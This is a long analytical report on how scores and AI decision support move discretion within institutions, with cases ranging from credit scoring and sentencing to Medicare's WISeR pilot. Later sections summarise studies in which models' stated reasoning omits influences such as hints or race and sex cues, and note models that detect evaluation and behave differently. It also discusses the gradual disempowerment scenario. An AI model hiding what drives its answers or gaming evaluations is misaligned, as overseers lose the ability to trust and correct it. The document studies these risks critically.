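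Other institutions may then come to rely on the number, which makes it harder for any one of them to drop it. Rating agencies wanted credit scores for bundles of mortgages, and English universities immediately began using the calculated grades to fill places. Hardly anyone outside the courtroom relied on judges following risk scores, which probably helps explain why judges could ignore the scores so easily.

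The evidence is weakest for the claim that people lose the skill to do without the number. Judges still knew how to sentence when the federal table became advisory, and teachers in England had already proposed the grades that replaced the formula's. The Dutch grants office did lose the skill, but by replacing the people who had it. The same happened with Dutch traffic fines. Until 1990, a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge might each consider why somebody had been speeding, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. After that, cameras and a central collection agency handled most cases, the fine for a given speed was fixed, and the agency's staff needed no legal training.

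Handing part of a decision to software may be worse than handing over all of it. Bovens and Zouridis cite a study of officials using expert systems, programs that apply legal rules to a case. The legal quality of decisions rose strongly when the software covered the whole decision. Most errors occurred when it covered only part, because officials relied on it too heavily for the parts it didn't cover.

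### Testing the rival explanations

Most of the cases fit several explanations for why institutions adopt numbers, so the most useful cases are those where the explanations predict different things. In parole, Burgess's table ranked prisoners well, yet hardly any other board copied it for forty years. The federal board adopted a score in the early 1970s, when it was under attack. Distrust of the board would predict that timing, whereas if accuracy were the reason, boards would have adopted scores decades earlier.

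The dam case also supports distrust as the explanation, because neither accuracy nor the cost of processing cases explains why the calculations became so elaborate. Robodebt supports cost-saving as the explanation instead, since the government adopted it to save money.

Bovens and Zouridis's conditions for full automation also mostly concern cost. These include laws written as if-then rules, many similar cases, a centralised organisation, and managers who want efficiency and have the support of lawyers and system designers. Distrust plays a smaller part, through a legal culture that values certainty and equal treatment.

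Officials who are free to override a number may still follow it to avoid blame. This motive seems to matter most where a superior can punish them for departing from the number. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia often overrode their tools, while American immigration officers almost never released people whom their tool recommended detaining. Brayne and Christin (2020), in *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, found a similar contrast when they observed a large urban police department and a mid-sized criminal court. Police officers were under direct pressure to use predictive software, while legal professionals could ignore theirs without consequences. Brayne and Christin connect this difference to closer supervision in the police.

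Fannie Mae kept asking lenders for credit scores that it no longer used in its own risk calculation. Trade between strangers best explains this, since a company interested only in prediction would have stopped asking.

Credit scoring also shows that the explanation can change over time. Lenders first adopted scorecards for prediction and for control over their branches. Scorecards then spread because of a demand for justification, and trade in mortgages later made a single score standard. Overall, distrust best explains the shift in authority for large or contested decisions, and cost best explains it for routine decisions made in great numbers, but neither explains why British actuaries kept their freedom to use their own judgment.

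### Where the discretion went

Bovens and Zouridis argue that system designers, legal staff and computer experts took over much of the discretion that officials lost, because they decide how to define vague terms and which databases to connect. Designers of the Dutch student finance system, for example, built in an interpretation of the travel expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. A misreading in the software affects everyone to whom the rule applies, not just the cases one official handles.

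Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, adds that an official could soften a rule for one person, but softening a programmed rule requires redesigning the system. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) likewise finds that discretion tends to move from many front-line officials to a few designers and data analysts.

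Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, are more optimistic and think automation can take over routine work, leaving officials with better information and more time for difficult cases. In one of their examples, a program in Spain's Valencia region flags possible irregularities in public contracts, and civil servants then decide what to do. Their view seems right where an institution keeps enough experienced staff for the difficult cases. The Dutch grants office did so only for appeals.

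Discretion can also become harder to see when it moves. Brayne and Christin found that police and legal professionals both feared that the software would devalue their experience and let managers watch them more closely. Both groups resisted by foot-dragging and by data obfuscation, or tampering with a system's data to make its output useless. *Algorithms in practice* reports that web journalists also dragged their feet, gamed the measure and criticised it openly. An officer who deliberately keeps poor records is still exercising discretion, but a defendant can hardly challenge it. The federal sentencing table moved discretion more openly, from judges to the prosecutors who chose the charges.

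Even a count of overrides can be a misleading measure of whether staff agree with a system. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel 2026) found that staff at a homelessness service overrode the official recommendation more often when housing had just become available. Overrides peaked on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. Staff seem to ration their exceptions, so a low override rate may reflect a shortage of housing rather than agreement.

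### What resistance achieved

The ranking below is based on what changed for the people whose cases were at stake. Professional closure here means a profession stopping outsiders from dictating its methods.

| Rank | Form of resistance | Strongest result | Effect on the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Litigation | Robodebt stopped, money repaid | Ended it |
| 2 | Mass protest | English grades replaced in four days | Ended it |
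| 3 | Refusal to be priced | Orme Dam dropped | Ended one project, kept the ratio |
| 4 | Bans on inputs | Race barred from credit formulas | Changed the inputs |
| 5 | Professional closure | British actuaries kept their choice of method | Prevented a compulsory table |
| 6 | Duty to give reasons | Refused borrowers could find and dispute errors | Left the score in place |
| 7 | Quiet non-use | Kentucky judges went back to their old bail habits | Left the score in place, mostly unused |

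Litigation comes first because it can force an unwilling institution to give way, although most systems end for other reasons. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 automated government systems that agencies in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. An agency's own doubts about effectiveness contributed to 31 of these decisions, criticism or protest by civil society to 26, critical reporting to 24 and legal action to 19. The categories overlap, and nine of the 19 legal actions were bans by city councils, not lawsuits.

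*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 campaigns against government and company algorithms. The owners had abandoned 24 of the algorithms, mostly by choice. When a court or regulator forced them to stop, it took much longer, often several years. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to settle a case about cuts to home care. Most owners who gave up an algorithm did not reopen the decisions they had made with it.

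In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency started using a system called MiDAS, which automatically accused about 40,000 people of fraud. The automated accusations stopped in 2015, but the people affected waited until 2024 for $20 million in compensation, after a settlement in 2017 and a state supreme court ruling in 2022. Dedyaev calls this a ratchet because one administrative decision started the system, but reversing it took years of outside pressure.

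The ratchet is not universal. Los Angeles County uses a predictive model to offer help to people at risk of homelessness and has not turned it into a means of punishment. Washington State's legislature twice passed ordinary laws that strengthened its support for young people leaving foster care, at fairly low cost. Dedyaev thinks the decisive difference is who bears the consequences of the system's mistakes. When the Los Angeles model is wrong, the county helps somebody who did not need it, whereas a mistake in Michigan meant a false accusation.

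Mass protest was much faster than litigation, although the teachers' grades made it unusually easy for England's government to give way. McCool, reviewing Espeland's book on Orme Dam, credits the Yavapai's success in keeping their land jointly to the tribe, which refused to sell, and to a group of "number-crunching bureaucrats" inside the Bureau of Reclamation. Espeland reports in *Legally Mediated Identity* that the tribe also gained a renewed sense of its own history and a great sense of empowerment.

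Duties to give reasons and bans on certain inputs did not end scoring. The bans still rank fairly high because charging people more for being Black had been a large and direct harm. The bans also moved discretion to the people who chose the remaining inputs.

Professional closure and quiet non-use would be near the top if the ranking went by who kept discretion. But judges' independence did not necessarily benefit defendants. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss 2023) cites research showing that Kentucky's judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

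Resistance in Pennsylvania, which Pruss studied directly, combined public objections with quiet non-use. In 2010, the legislature ordered a risk score for sentencing. The state's sentencing commission received more than 100 public statements about its drafts, most of them hostile, and removed the most disputed features one at a time. By the time courts began using the tool in 2020, judges no longer saw a score. For defendants rated low or high risk, the form suggested only that the judge seek "additional information", usually a background report.

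Most of the 15 judges Pruss interviewed ignored the sentencing tool, and even strong supporters of risk assessment found it unhelpful. The commission's own early analysis found no effect on sentencing. Pruss blames local habits in ordering background reports, the removal of so many features from the tool, and poor communication with judges, rather than a general distrust of algorithms. Only 17 per cent of the judges Pruss approached agreed to talk, and they probably knew more about such tools than most judges.

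### What the sample leaves out

Scandals produce inquiries, lawsuits and newspaper coverage, while a system that works, or does harm that nobody notices, leaves far fewer records. Redden and colleagues had to find their 61 systems by asking experts and searching public documents, because most governments publish no list of the systems they use. Johnson and colleagues chose cases partly by how much public information existed. Dedyaev also warns that records are most plentiful where a change caused conflict. The historical cases have the same bias, since much of what we know about Robodebt comes from a royal commission and much of what we know about race-based insurance comes from legislatures and courts.

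The sample therefore probably exaggerates both how often these systems do serious harm and how often resistance succeeds. It also favours systems that send people a bill, a grade or a refusal. Canada publishes a register of its government's AI systems, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) finds that about 86 per cent of those listed are for government employees to use. If an official consults such a system before refusing someone's application, the applicant may never learn that the system existed.

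The Dutch grants office may be a more typical case than Robodebt. According to Bovens and Zouridis, politicians approved the computers and the changes in the rules, but never openly debated whether they wanted the office that resulted. Students complained about poor service in the 1990s, but a student whom the old officials would have refused a grant for arriving by car had no reason to complain, and probably never knew that they would have refused it.

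## AI decision support in institutions today

Many institutions now use AI for decision support, in which a system advises and a human formally decides. The Dutch student grants office once used its computer the same way, but today's systems are far more capable, and it is harder to tell how much the human contributes.

### Medicare's prior-authorisation pilot

Traditional Medicare, the American government's health insurance for older people, has rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot called WISeR in six states. For more than a dozen treatments, such as steroid injections in the spine, doctors there must either get approval in advance or go through the same review after treatment,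 before Medicare pays.

One technology company in each state handles the requests. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says that the aim is "auto-approvals" wherever possible, and that a human clinician must review every refusal. Medicare's regular claims contractor formally approves or denies the payment, but it must follow the company's decision. GAO (2026), Congress's auditor, concluded that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies. It meant a transfer from one set of private contractors to another, not from people to machines. But contractors had previously reviewed fewer than 1 per cent of claims by hand, so in practice much of the lost discretion had belonged to the patients' doctors.

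CMS has not published an override rate. The nearest figure is for Texas, where PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that about 62 per cent of requests are approved at first and 84 per cent after review. Of every 100 requests, 38 are not approved at first, and reviewers approve 22 of those, or 58 per cent. The founder of the company handling Oklahoma's requests told Think Global Health that 88 per cent pass immediately and that a doctor and a nurse examine the rest. Neither state's figures show what the software recommended, because a request may stall over a missing document. They also leave out any mistaken approvals, because no clinician has to review an approval. An engineer at one of the companies told Think Global Health that the AI differs little from older text-analysis software and that CMS employees make the final decisions, which contradicts the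 agency's account.

The companies earn a share of the average price of each treatment they refuse, and nothing for approving one. They lose the payment if the refusal is later reversed. One consultant guessed that the share might be 20 per cent, in which case refusing a $10,000 treatment would earn $2,000. CMS lowers the pay of companies with poor scores for accuracy and speed, but only by 5 to 10 per cent, according to records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained in a lawsuit. A company with poor scores would still earn at least $1,800 for that refusal. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. The Ohio company warned CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve everything until the software worked, so a patient's chance of approval depended partly on how complete the local company's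 software was.

Dedyaev argues that welfare systems drift towards control because a budget office can count money saved and violations found but can hardly count harm prevented. WISeR has the same imbalance in its contract, which puts a price on a refusal but not on a month of avoidable back pain.

Patients also have limited means of appeal. DLA Piper (2026) explains that they can appeal only after the doctor has performed the treatment and submitted a claim. If a hospital will not operate without approval, the patient has nothing to appeal, although the doctor may resubmit the request as often as necessary. A letter from the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) cites a federal inspector's finding that private Medicare plans reversed 75 per cent of refusals on appeal. People probably appeal their strongest cases, so the error rate among all refusals should be lower, but a first refusal is still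 poor evidence that a treatment was unnecessary.

### Hiring, benefits and the drafting of rules

Employers usually say that their recruiters make the hiring decisions and the software only sorts applicants. Derek Mobley, who had applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's software, doubted this, partly because one rejection reached him at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions. In May 2025 a federal judge let his age-discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. A recruiter who never opens an applicant's file cannot overrule the software's ranking, and employers seldom publish how often recruiters advance applicants it ranked low.

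AI can also collect evidence while people continue to make the judgment. Jabarian and Henkel, in *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), studied 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs, whom a recruitment firm randomly assigned to a human or an AI interviewer. Human recruiters then read the results and decided whether to offer each applicant a job. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12 per cent more job offers, and more of those hired were still in the job a month later. The AI interviews seem to have given the recruiters better evidence.

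In welfare administration, the child-protection office of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gives staff a score for each report of neglect or abuse. The county stresses that supervisors have full discretion, but *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) lists it among the places that require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for an override. If so, some authority has passed to the score. Nevada went further in 2024, when it hired Google to build a system that would read the transcripts of unemployment appeals and draft rulings for a human referee to check and sign. Officials hoped that a ruling that used to take hours might take five minutes, which would leave the referee little time to read the transcript.

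American agencies have begun to use language models to write and repeal rules. In July 2025 *The Washington Post* reported on a tool that had produced decisions on 1,083 sections of housing regulations in under two weeks. An employee said it had misread the law in several places. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and that a presenter had told staff it could do 80 to 90 per cent of the writing. Officials still sign these rules, and the public can comment on them. But an override rate hardly makes sense for a draft, because an editor may change every sentence without changing what the draft regulates.

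### What a language model changes

Somebody had to fill in the answers to the ten or twelve questions on a lender's scorecard, but a language model can read the file itself. Slides that WISeR's Ohio company presented to the Ohio State Medical Association (2026) describe tuning AI "to find specific information across submitted charts". In the older cases, an institution had to agree on a standard record before it could rely on a number, and the argument about categories gave opponents something to attack. An agency that uses a language model can skip that argument. The model still has to classify which of a doctor's remarks count as evidence of severe pain, but no table shows how it does this.

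A single model can summarise a file, compare it with the rules, recommend an outcome and write the letter. Goldsmith and Yang see an advantage in this, because an official can question the system, refine the request and notice their own assumptions. Officials could never do this with a scorecard. However, Virginia's sentencing commission could check its score against whether people had reoffended, while an official who asks a model for advice on a new kind of problem usually has no record of how often it is right.

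Scorecards also stayed the same until someone revised them, whereas a supplier may replace a language model several times a year, so two people with identical files who apply in March and June may face different systems. The Food and Drug Administration partly addresses this problem in medicine by letting the makers of AI devices set out planned changes in advance (Rost, 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*). Benefits offices and employers rarely have to do anything comparable.

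Rost also extends Burrell's account of opacity. Publishing the formula would have removed most of the secrecy around the risk score used on Eric Loomis. But some recent models can detect that they are being evaluated and behave differently, so an agency with full access to a model might still learn little from its tests about how the model will treat real applicants. Working alone, Rost rated six governance arrangements, and offers the pattern as a hypothesis. The weakest arrangements in the sample also govern the most capable systems, so it is hard to tell whether weak governance or greater capability causes the trouble.

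### Whether the stated reasons drove the answer

A language model will explain any recommendation in clear prose, and several experiments have tested whether the explanation is true. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so a complete account of its reasoning would have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Explanations that omitted the hint were on average longer than those that included it.

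Those hints were artificial. Karvonen and Marks tested a more realistic task in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), where they had models screen CVs that differed only in signs of race and sex. Once the instructions included realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave no sign that race or sex had affected their decisions.

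Other results are more encouraging. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues asked models whether one thing was larger than another, then asked the reverse. A model that answers yes both times, with a plausible argument for each, cannot be reporting a real comparison. GPT-4o-mini did this in 13 per cent of the pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in only 0.04 per cent when allowed to reason at length. So the same model could look nearly faultless in one test and unreliable in another. Its explanations may be adequate for a question of fact and still leave out an influence that nobody thought to look for, which is what matters to a rejected applicant. These models are now old and the exact rates are out of date, but anyone with access to a newer model can repeat the tests.

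### When reasons cost nothing

A duty to give reasons used to work partly because writing them took effort. A loan officer who had to spend an hour on a memo before lending to someone below the cut-off score would do it only for a borrower she believed in. If a model can write the memo in seconds, exceptions take less effort, and in that respect the score constrains her less. Her manager can restore the constraint by counting her exceptions instead of reading her reasons.

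The larger change is probably for institutions, which can now attach a page of individual reasons to every refusal for about the price of a form letter. In 1990, an appeal judge could at least infer from a sentencing explanation that someone had thought about the defendant for as long as it took to write, but a generated explanation doesn't justify that inference. A few hundred fluent words that nobody reads would look more convincing in a file than Kentucky's few words did, but would constrain an official no better.

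Credit lenders' reason codes were crude, but lenders calculated them from the same points that produced the score. A letter written by a language model may have no such connection to the decision. It may help to ask for a test of the model instead of a written explanation. Suppose an agency runs an applicant's file 20 times and the model recommends refusal 18 times. The agency then changes only her age and runs the file another 20 times, and the model recommends refusal 4 times. This shows that age influenced the recommendation, regardless of what the letter said. The EU's Court of Justice suggested a similar kind of explanation for credit scores. Like the letters, such tests take little work because the model can produce them quickly. But the agency has to keep the file, the instructions and the exact version of the model, and someone outside the agency must be able to demand the test.

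Even when reasons for a decision are easy to produce, the people affected may not receive them. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters in which CMS criticized WISeR's contractors. CMS had learned that the Arizona company had sent no decision letters, and it complained to the Washington company about blank or incomplete ones.

### Green's case against human oversight

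Governments have mostly responded to these problems by requiring a human to be involved in decisions. Green examined 41 policies of this kind, 23 of them laws or bills. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, including all ten documents about American risk scores. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines that precisely.

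An agency can get around the first kind of rule by having somebody approve each result without looking at it. The second kind relies on people with discretion to catch the system's mistakes, and Green finds that they mostly do not. Police officers in London checking a live facial-recognition system judged its matches correct at three times the true rate. American judges, including those in Kentucky and Virginia, often rejected the risk scores they were given, but Green finds that this usually made matters worse. Meaningful oversight is supposed to also require that people understand the system and consider other evidence. Yet in several experiments, explanations made people trust wrong advice more, and people kept relying on the machine even after training and explicit instructions to check it.

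Green thinks it is close to impossible for staff to oversee a predictive system. An agency buys the system because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to find the system's errors, which is harder than making the original prediction.

Oversight rules therefore do harm, he argues, because they make doubtful systems acceptable. Austria's employment service praised the precision of an algorithm for sorting job-seekers, then called it only a "second opinion" when people objected. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man based on a facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective was disciplined, but the people who had chosen the system kept it. The judgment in Loomis's case has a similar flaw. It allows a score only to accompany a sentence the judge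 would have given anyway, so the score has no use unless it changes the sentence, which would mean the safeguard had failed.

Green wants agencies to explain in writing why an algorithm suits a decision, give evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get democratic approval before using it. This puts the burden on the leaders who choose the system, which seems right. His evidence against overrides is less conclusive than he suggests. Whether an override makes a decision worse depends on what the decision is for, and Virginia's judges had defensible reasons to treat young offenders more gently than their scores implied. Green also cites a study of Allegheny County, where a fault made the system display wrong scores for a time. Staff had other information about each family and caught many of the errors, following the wrong scores less often than correct ones.

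### How far people defer to AI advice

Newer experiments support Green on deference. Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were correct 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent. Bad advice misled even experienced specialists, though much less often.

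In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations, some with recommendations from a simulated AI that favoured one race. People chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no biased recommendation, but chose the AI's preferred group up to 90 per cent of the time when they had one. The participants were not professional recruiters and nobody's job was at stake, so the figure may exaggerate the effect in real hiring, but it suggests that reviewers are unlikely to notice bias unprompted.

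People can also trust a machine too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and the others 74, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who could consult it had good advice available and made little use of it.

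A reviewer will find it hard to improve a system that is already accurate. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 wrong. Each override either corrects an error or creates one, so overriding helps only if more than half of the overridden decisions were wrong. A reviewer who picked decisions at random would find a wrong one one time in ten. If she overrides 60 decisions and 35 of them were wrong, she has done much better than chance, but she has also created 25 new errors, so the total falls only from 100 to 90. If the system had made 400 errors, the same skill at spotting them would have reduced the total by much more.

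The broadest review, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination did better than either alone when the humans outperformed the AI on their own. Tasks such as writing also showed gains, though far fewer experiments covered them. So as systems improve, an official who checks every decision will tend to add less accuracy, even if the official is as skilled as before.

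People and AI can still achieve more together when the work is divided differently. In Sweden two radiologists normally read every breast scan. In a trial of more than 100,000 women, reported by Hernström and colleagues in 2025, an AI score determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan, and the radiologists saw the places the AI had marked. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the usual method, and had 44 per cent fewer readings to do. Patients clearly gained, but the trial did not test the AI alone, so we can't tell from it how much the radiologists added. Biopsies could also settle who was right, a check that benefits offices usually lack. Green mentions a simpler improvement that worked in experiments, which is to make people record their own view before they see the machine's output.

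### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including many used for hiring, credit and public benefits. The supplier must design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, reject its output and stop it. The institution using the system must choose overseers with the necessary training and authority. The Act also requires that overseers be made aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine, though Green's evidence suggests that awareness does little to reduce it.

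None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, which Cooley says took effect on 27 July, postponed them. Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The Slovenian regulator AKOS says in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the Act's basic approach is unchanged. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and complains that Brussels has only given itself more time. A job applicant might object to the delay for the opposite reason, since until the end of 2027 she has to rely mainly on older law, including the data protection rules that the Court of Justice applied to SCHUFA's credit scores.

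In the United States, the White House budget office told federal agencies in April 2025 to identify "high-impact" AI, systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to test these systems, assess their effects, train the staff who oversee them and give affected people a way to appeal. They were to stop using any system that fell short unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver. The states regulate private insurers separately. Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) finds that more states now press health plans to show that AI complements human judgment in medical reviews.

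These rules mostly apply after an agency has chosen a system, but GAO's opinion on WISeR dealt with the choice itself. GAO found that the notice creating the pilot was a rule, which the health department should have sent to Congress before it took effect. The department had called the notice guidance and did not send it. In July 2026, after companies had been deciding requests for six months, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The temporary law that funds the pilot expires on 11 December.

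## Testing the gradual disempowerment argument against the record

Medicare's pilot still requires a clinician to review every refusal, and Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals keeps a human referee to sign each ruling. The gradual disempowerment argument concerns what happens to institutions once they no longer need such people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a scenario in which AI takes over people's roles one at a time, until people have lost their influence over the economy, culture and the state and cannot realistically get it back. Most earlier work on catastrophic risk from AI was instead about deliberate misuse or a system that suddenly seizes control.

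### Why institutions might stop serving people

The gradual disempowerment argument holds that institutions serve people partly because of elections and laws, and partly because institutions depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Cultures have had to keep their members productive or die out. AI that does this work better or more cheaply removes the need for people, without anyone intending harm. A company that keeps its human staff out of loyalty loses business to competitors that use AI instead.

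The losses then make one another worse. People who earn no wages pay no income tax, so their government has less reason to please them and is less likely to tax AI companies for their benefit. If AI systems also write most of what people read, those systems influence whether anybody objects.

The state matters most here, because it is supposed to correct the other two. An official who finds a rule absurd can bend it, delay it or tell a journalist, and a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd. This discretion ties a government to what ordinary people will tolerate, even where nobody votes. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to replace such people gradually. Politicians would still pass the laws, but would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing ones mean. They suggest that governments might come to see human decisions as "an inefficiency or security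 risk", in a passage that the researcher Tom Davidson quotes in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Such a government would employ fewer people who could object, even if it never turned against its citizens.

If this is how institutions drift, the historical cases should show some of the same pattern. Authority should move in small steps, and institutions that hold out should lose to those that don't. People should keep the formal power to override the system but stop using it, and undoing the change should get harder.

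### Small steps, competitors and overrides

The Dutch student grants office fits the first claim best, since it automated one task after another for thirty years. American credit scoring also spread gradually, lender by lender. But the federal sentencing table took effect on a single day, President Reagan imposed cost-benefit analysis four weeks after taking office, and England replaced its exams with a formula within five months. These three decisions were made openly, so opponents knew whom to blame. Even where change came in small steps, that is weak evidence for the argument, because ordinary reform also happens that way.

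Competition forced some institutions to adopt quantitative systems. Fannie Mae, for instance, had little choice but to follow Freddie Mac in using credit scores. But British life offices that ignored mortality tables carried on for decades, and some American insurers ignored race and were not ruined by competitors that priced by it. Courts and benefits offices don't compete for customers, and a Kentucky judge who disregarded the risk score lost nothing by it. In government the pressure came from budgets, as with Robodebt, or from superiors, as with immigration officers. The argument also relies on rivalry between countries, each afraid that another will automate faster, and none of these cases tests that part of it.

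The prediction about overrides came true for the Dutch grants officials, many loan officers and the immigration officers. It failed for judges in Kentucky and Virginia, and for federal judges once the sentencing table became advisory. Superiors could punish the first group much more easily than the second. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) adds that a system which can only give advice gains control as fast as its user stops second-guessing it. The system's own answers affect that rate, so a safety check before launch can miss the problem. Virginia's judges, by contrast, seem to have used their score less over time. However, that score predicted reoffending poorly, and they might have come to rely on a better one.

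### Whether reversal gets harder

We cannot conclude from these cases that older systems are harder to remove. England's grades lasted four days, and race-based insurance prices lasted about eighty years after the first law against them. But any system that survives for eighty years is old by the time it ends, whatever kept it going.

How hard these systems were to reverse is a better test of the gradual disempowerment argument than how gradually institutions adopted them. After 17 years with a binding sentencing table, federal judges could still sentence without one because the courts had kept the judges. The EPA stopped pricing cleaner air in one rule, 45 years after Reagan's order. But the Dutch grants office had replaced the officials who knew how to assess a student, and American lenders could not easily drop the credit score while investors, rating agencies and loan buyers all expected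 one. Dependence made reversal difficult in those two cases, and it can grow quickly or slowly.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a process in which institutions delegate more to AI because human deliberation looks slow and expensive by comparison. People then lose the ability to do the work and, with it, the ability to challenge how AI does it, until the loss is irreversible. The cases support the early steps better than the later ones. Cost did drive delegation, but there is little sign that officials who stayed in their jobs forgot how to make decisions.

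*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost effective influence and will never have a realistic means of restoring it. None of the historical cases comes close to meeting the second condition. Even the Dutch grants office could have hired and trained new assessors.

### Whether officials protected the public

Kulveit and colleagues treat officials' discretion as a link between institutions and human values. In the cases examined here, that discretion often reflected the values of the particular officials. A Dutch official gave a girl less money because she could sew, and staff at Household Finance marked applicants as Black or Spanish. Kentucky's judges overrode recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants. Replacing such people does remove a safeguard, but it also protected some people from their judgment.

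Human staff did not reliably prevent harm either. Before Robodebt began, government lawyers warned that it was unlawful, and their colleagues ran it anyway. Dutch tax officials enforced the all-or-nothing repayment rule for years. The most open resistance came from federal judges, who are appointed for life. Discretion seems to protect the public mainly when the official is hard to dismiss, and most of the officials whom AI might replace are easier to dismiss than judges.

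The cases also allow a rough test of the idea that governments look after the people whose work they need. Dutch parents received the childcare allowance because they worked, while Robodebt pursued people who had been unemployed. If the idea were right, the Dutch parents should have got relief sooner, but they waited about 15 years and the Australians about three. Two cases cannot refute the idea, and the parents waited so long in large part because a court kept ruling against them. Still, the comparison suggests that courts can help people whose labour a government hardly needs.

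### Jedlička's critique

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the scenario leaves out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he writes that Kulveit and colleagues describe positive feedback, in which each loss makes the next more likely, but no negative feedback that would slow the process. In their scenario, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. They mention revolt only briefly and assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it.

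His historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He concedes that the direct effects of both protests were often short-lived. But AI threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. The British actuaries, who kept Parliament from prescribing their methods, are an encouraging precedent for that group.

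Jedlička also expects countries to diverge because their laws and institutions differ. Insurance rules support this view, since the European Union banned prices based on sex while American insurers can still charge them. He thinks the expectation of extremely powerful AI could alone cause enough upheaval to change how companies and governments develop it, a possibility he calls a "social singularity".

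Negative feedback can stop the human share of decisions from shrinking towards zero. Suppose an agency each year hands over to AI a tenth of the decisions its staff still make. With no opposition, people make 35 per cent of the decisions after ten years and 12 per cent after twenty. If courts and protesters also win back 5 per cent of the automated decisions every year, the human share levels off at one-third, because a tenth of one-third equals a twentieth of the remaining two-thirds. If they win back only 1 per cent a year, it levels off at 9 per cent.

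Jedlička is right that a forecast that ignores resistance is unreliable, but resistance helps only while it stays strong. Kulveit and colleagues have a reason to think it will weaken, since AI may also replace the people who resist. The cases include plenty of resistance, but they cannot settle whether it will weaken, because systems that nobody fought left fewer records and several victories were partial.

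Jedlička concedes that a government that suppresses a revolt may come out stronger, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any revolt. He also says that societies have often escaped their technological traps, but that this record may reflect survivorship bias, and that they may not escape when the machines think better than people do.

### Rescue from another institution

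Kulveit replied to a related family of objections in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025). When someone worries about the economy, critics answer that the state can regulate companies. When the worry is about the state, they answer that culture can restrain it, and when it is about culture, that people with money can influence it. Kulveit finds each answer reasonable by itself, but he calls the pattern a shell game because each answer moves the problem to another system that is also coming to need people less.

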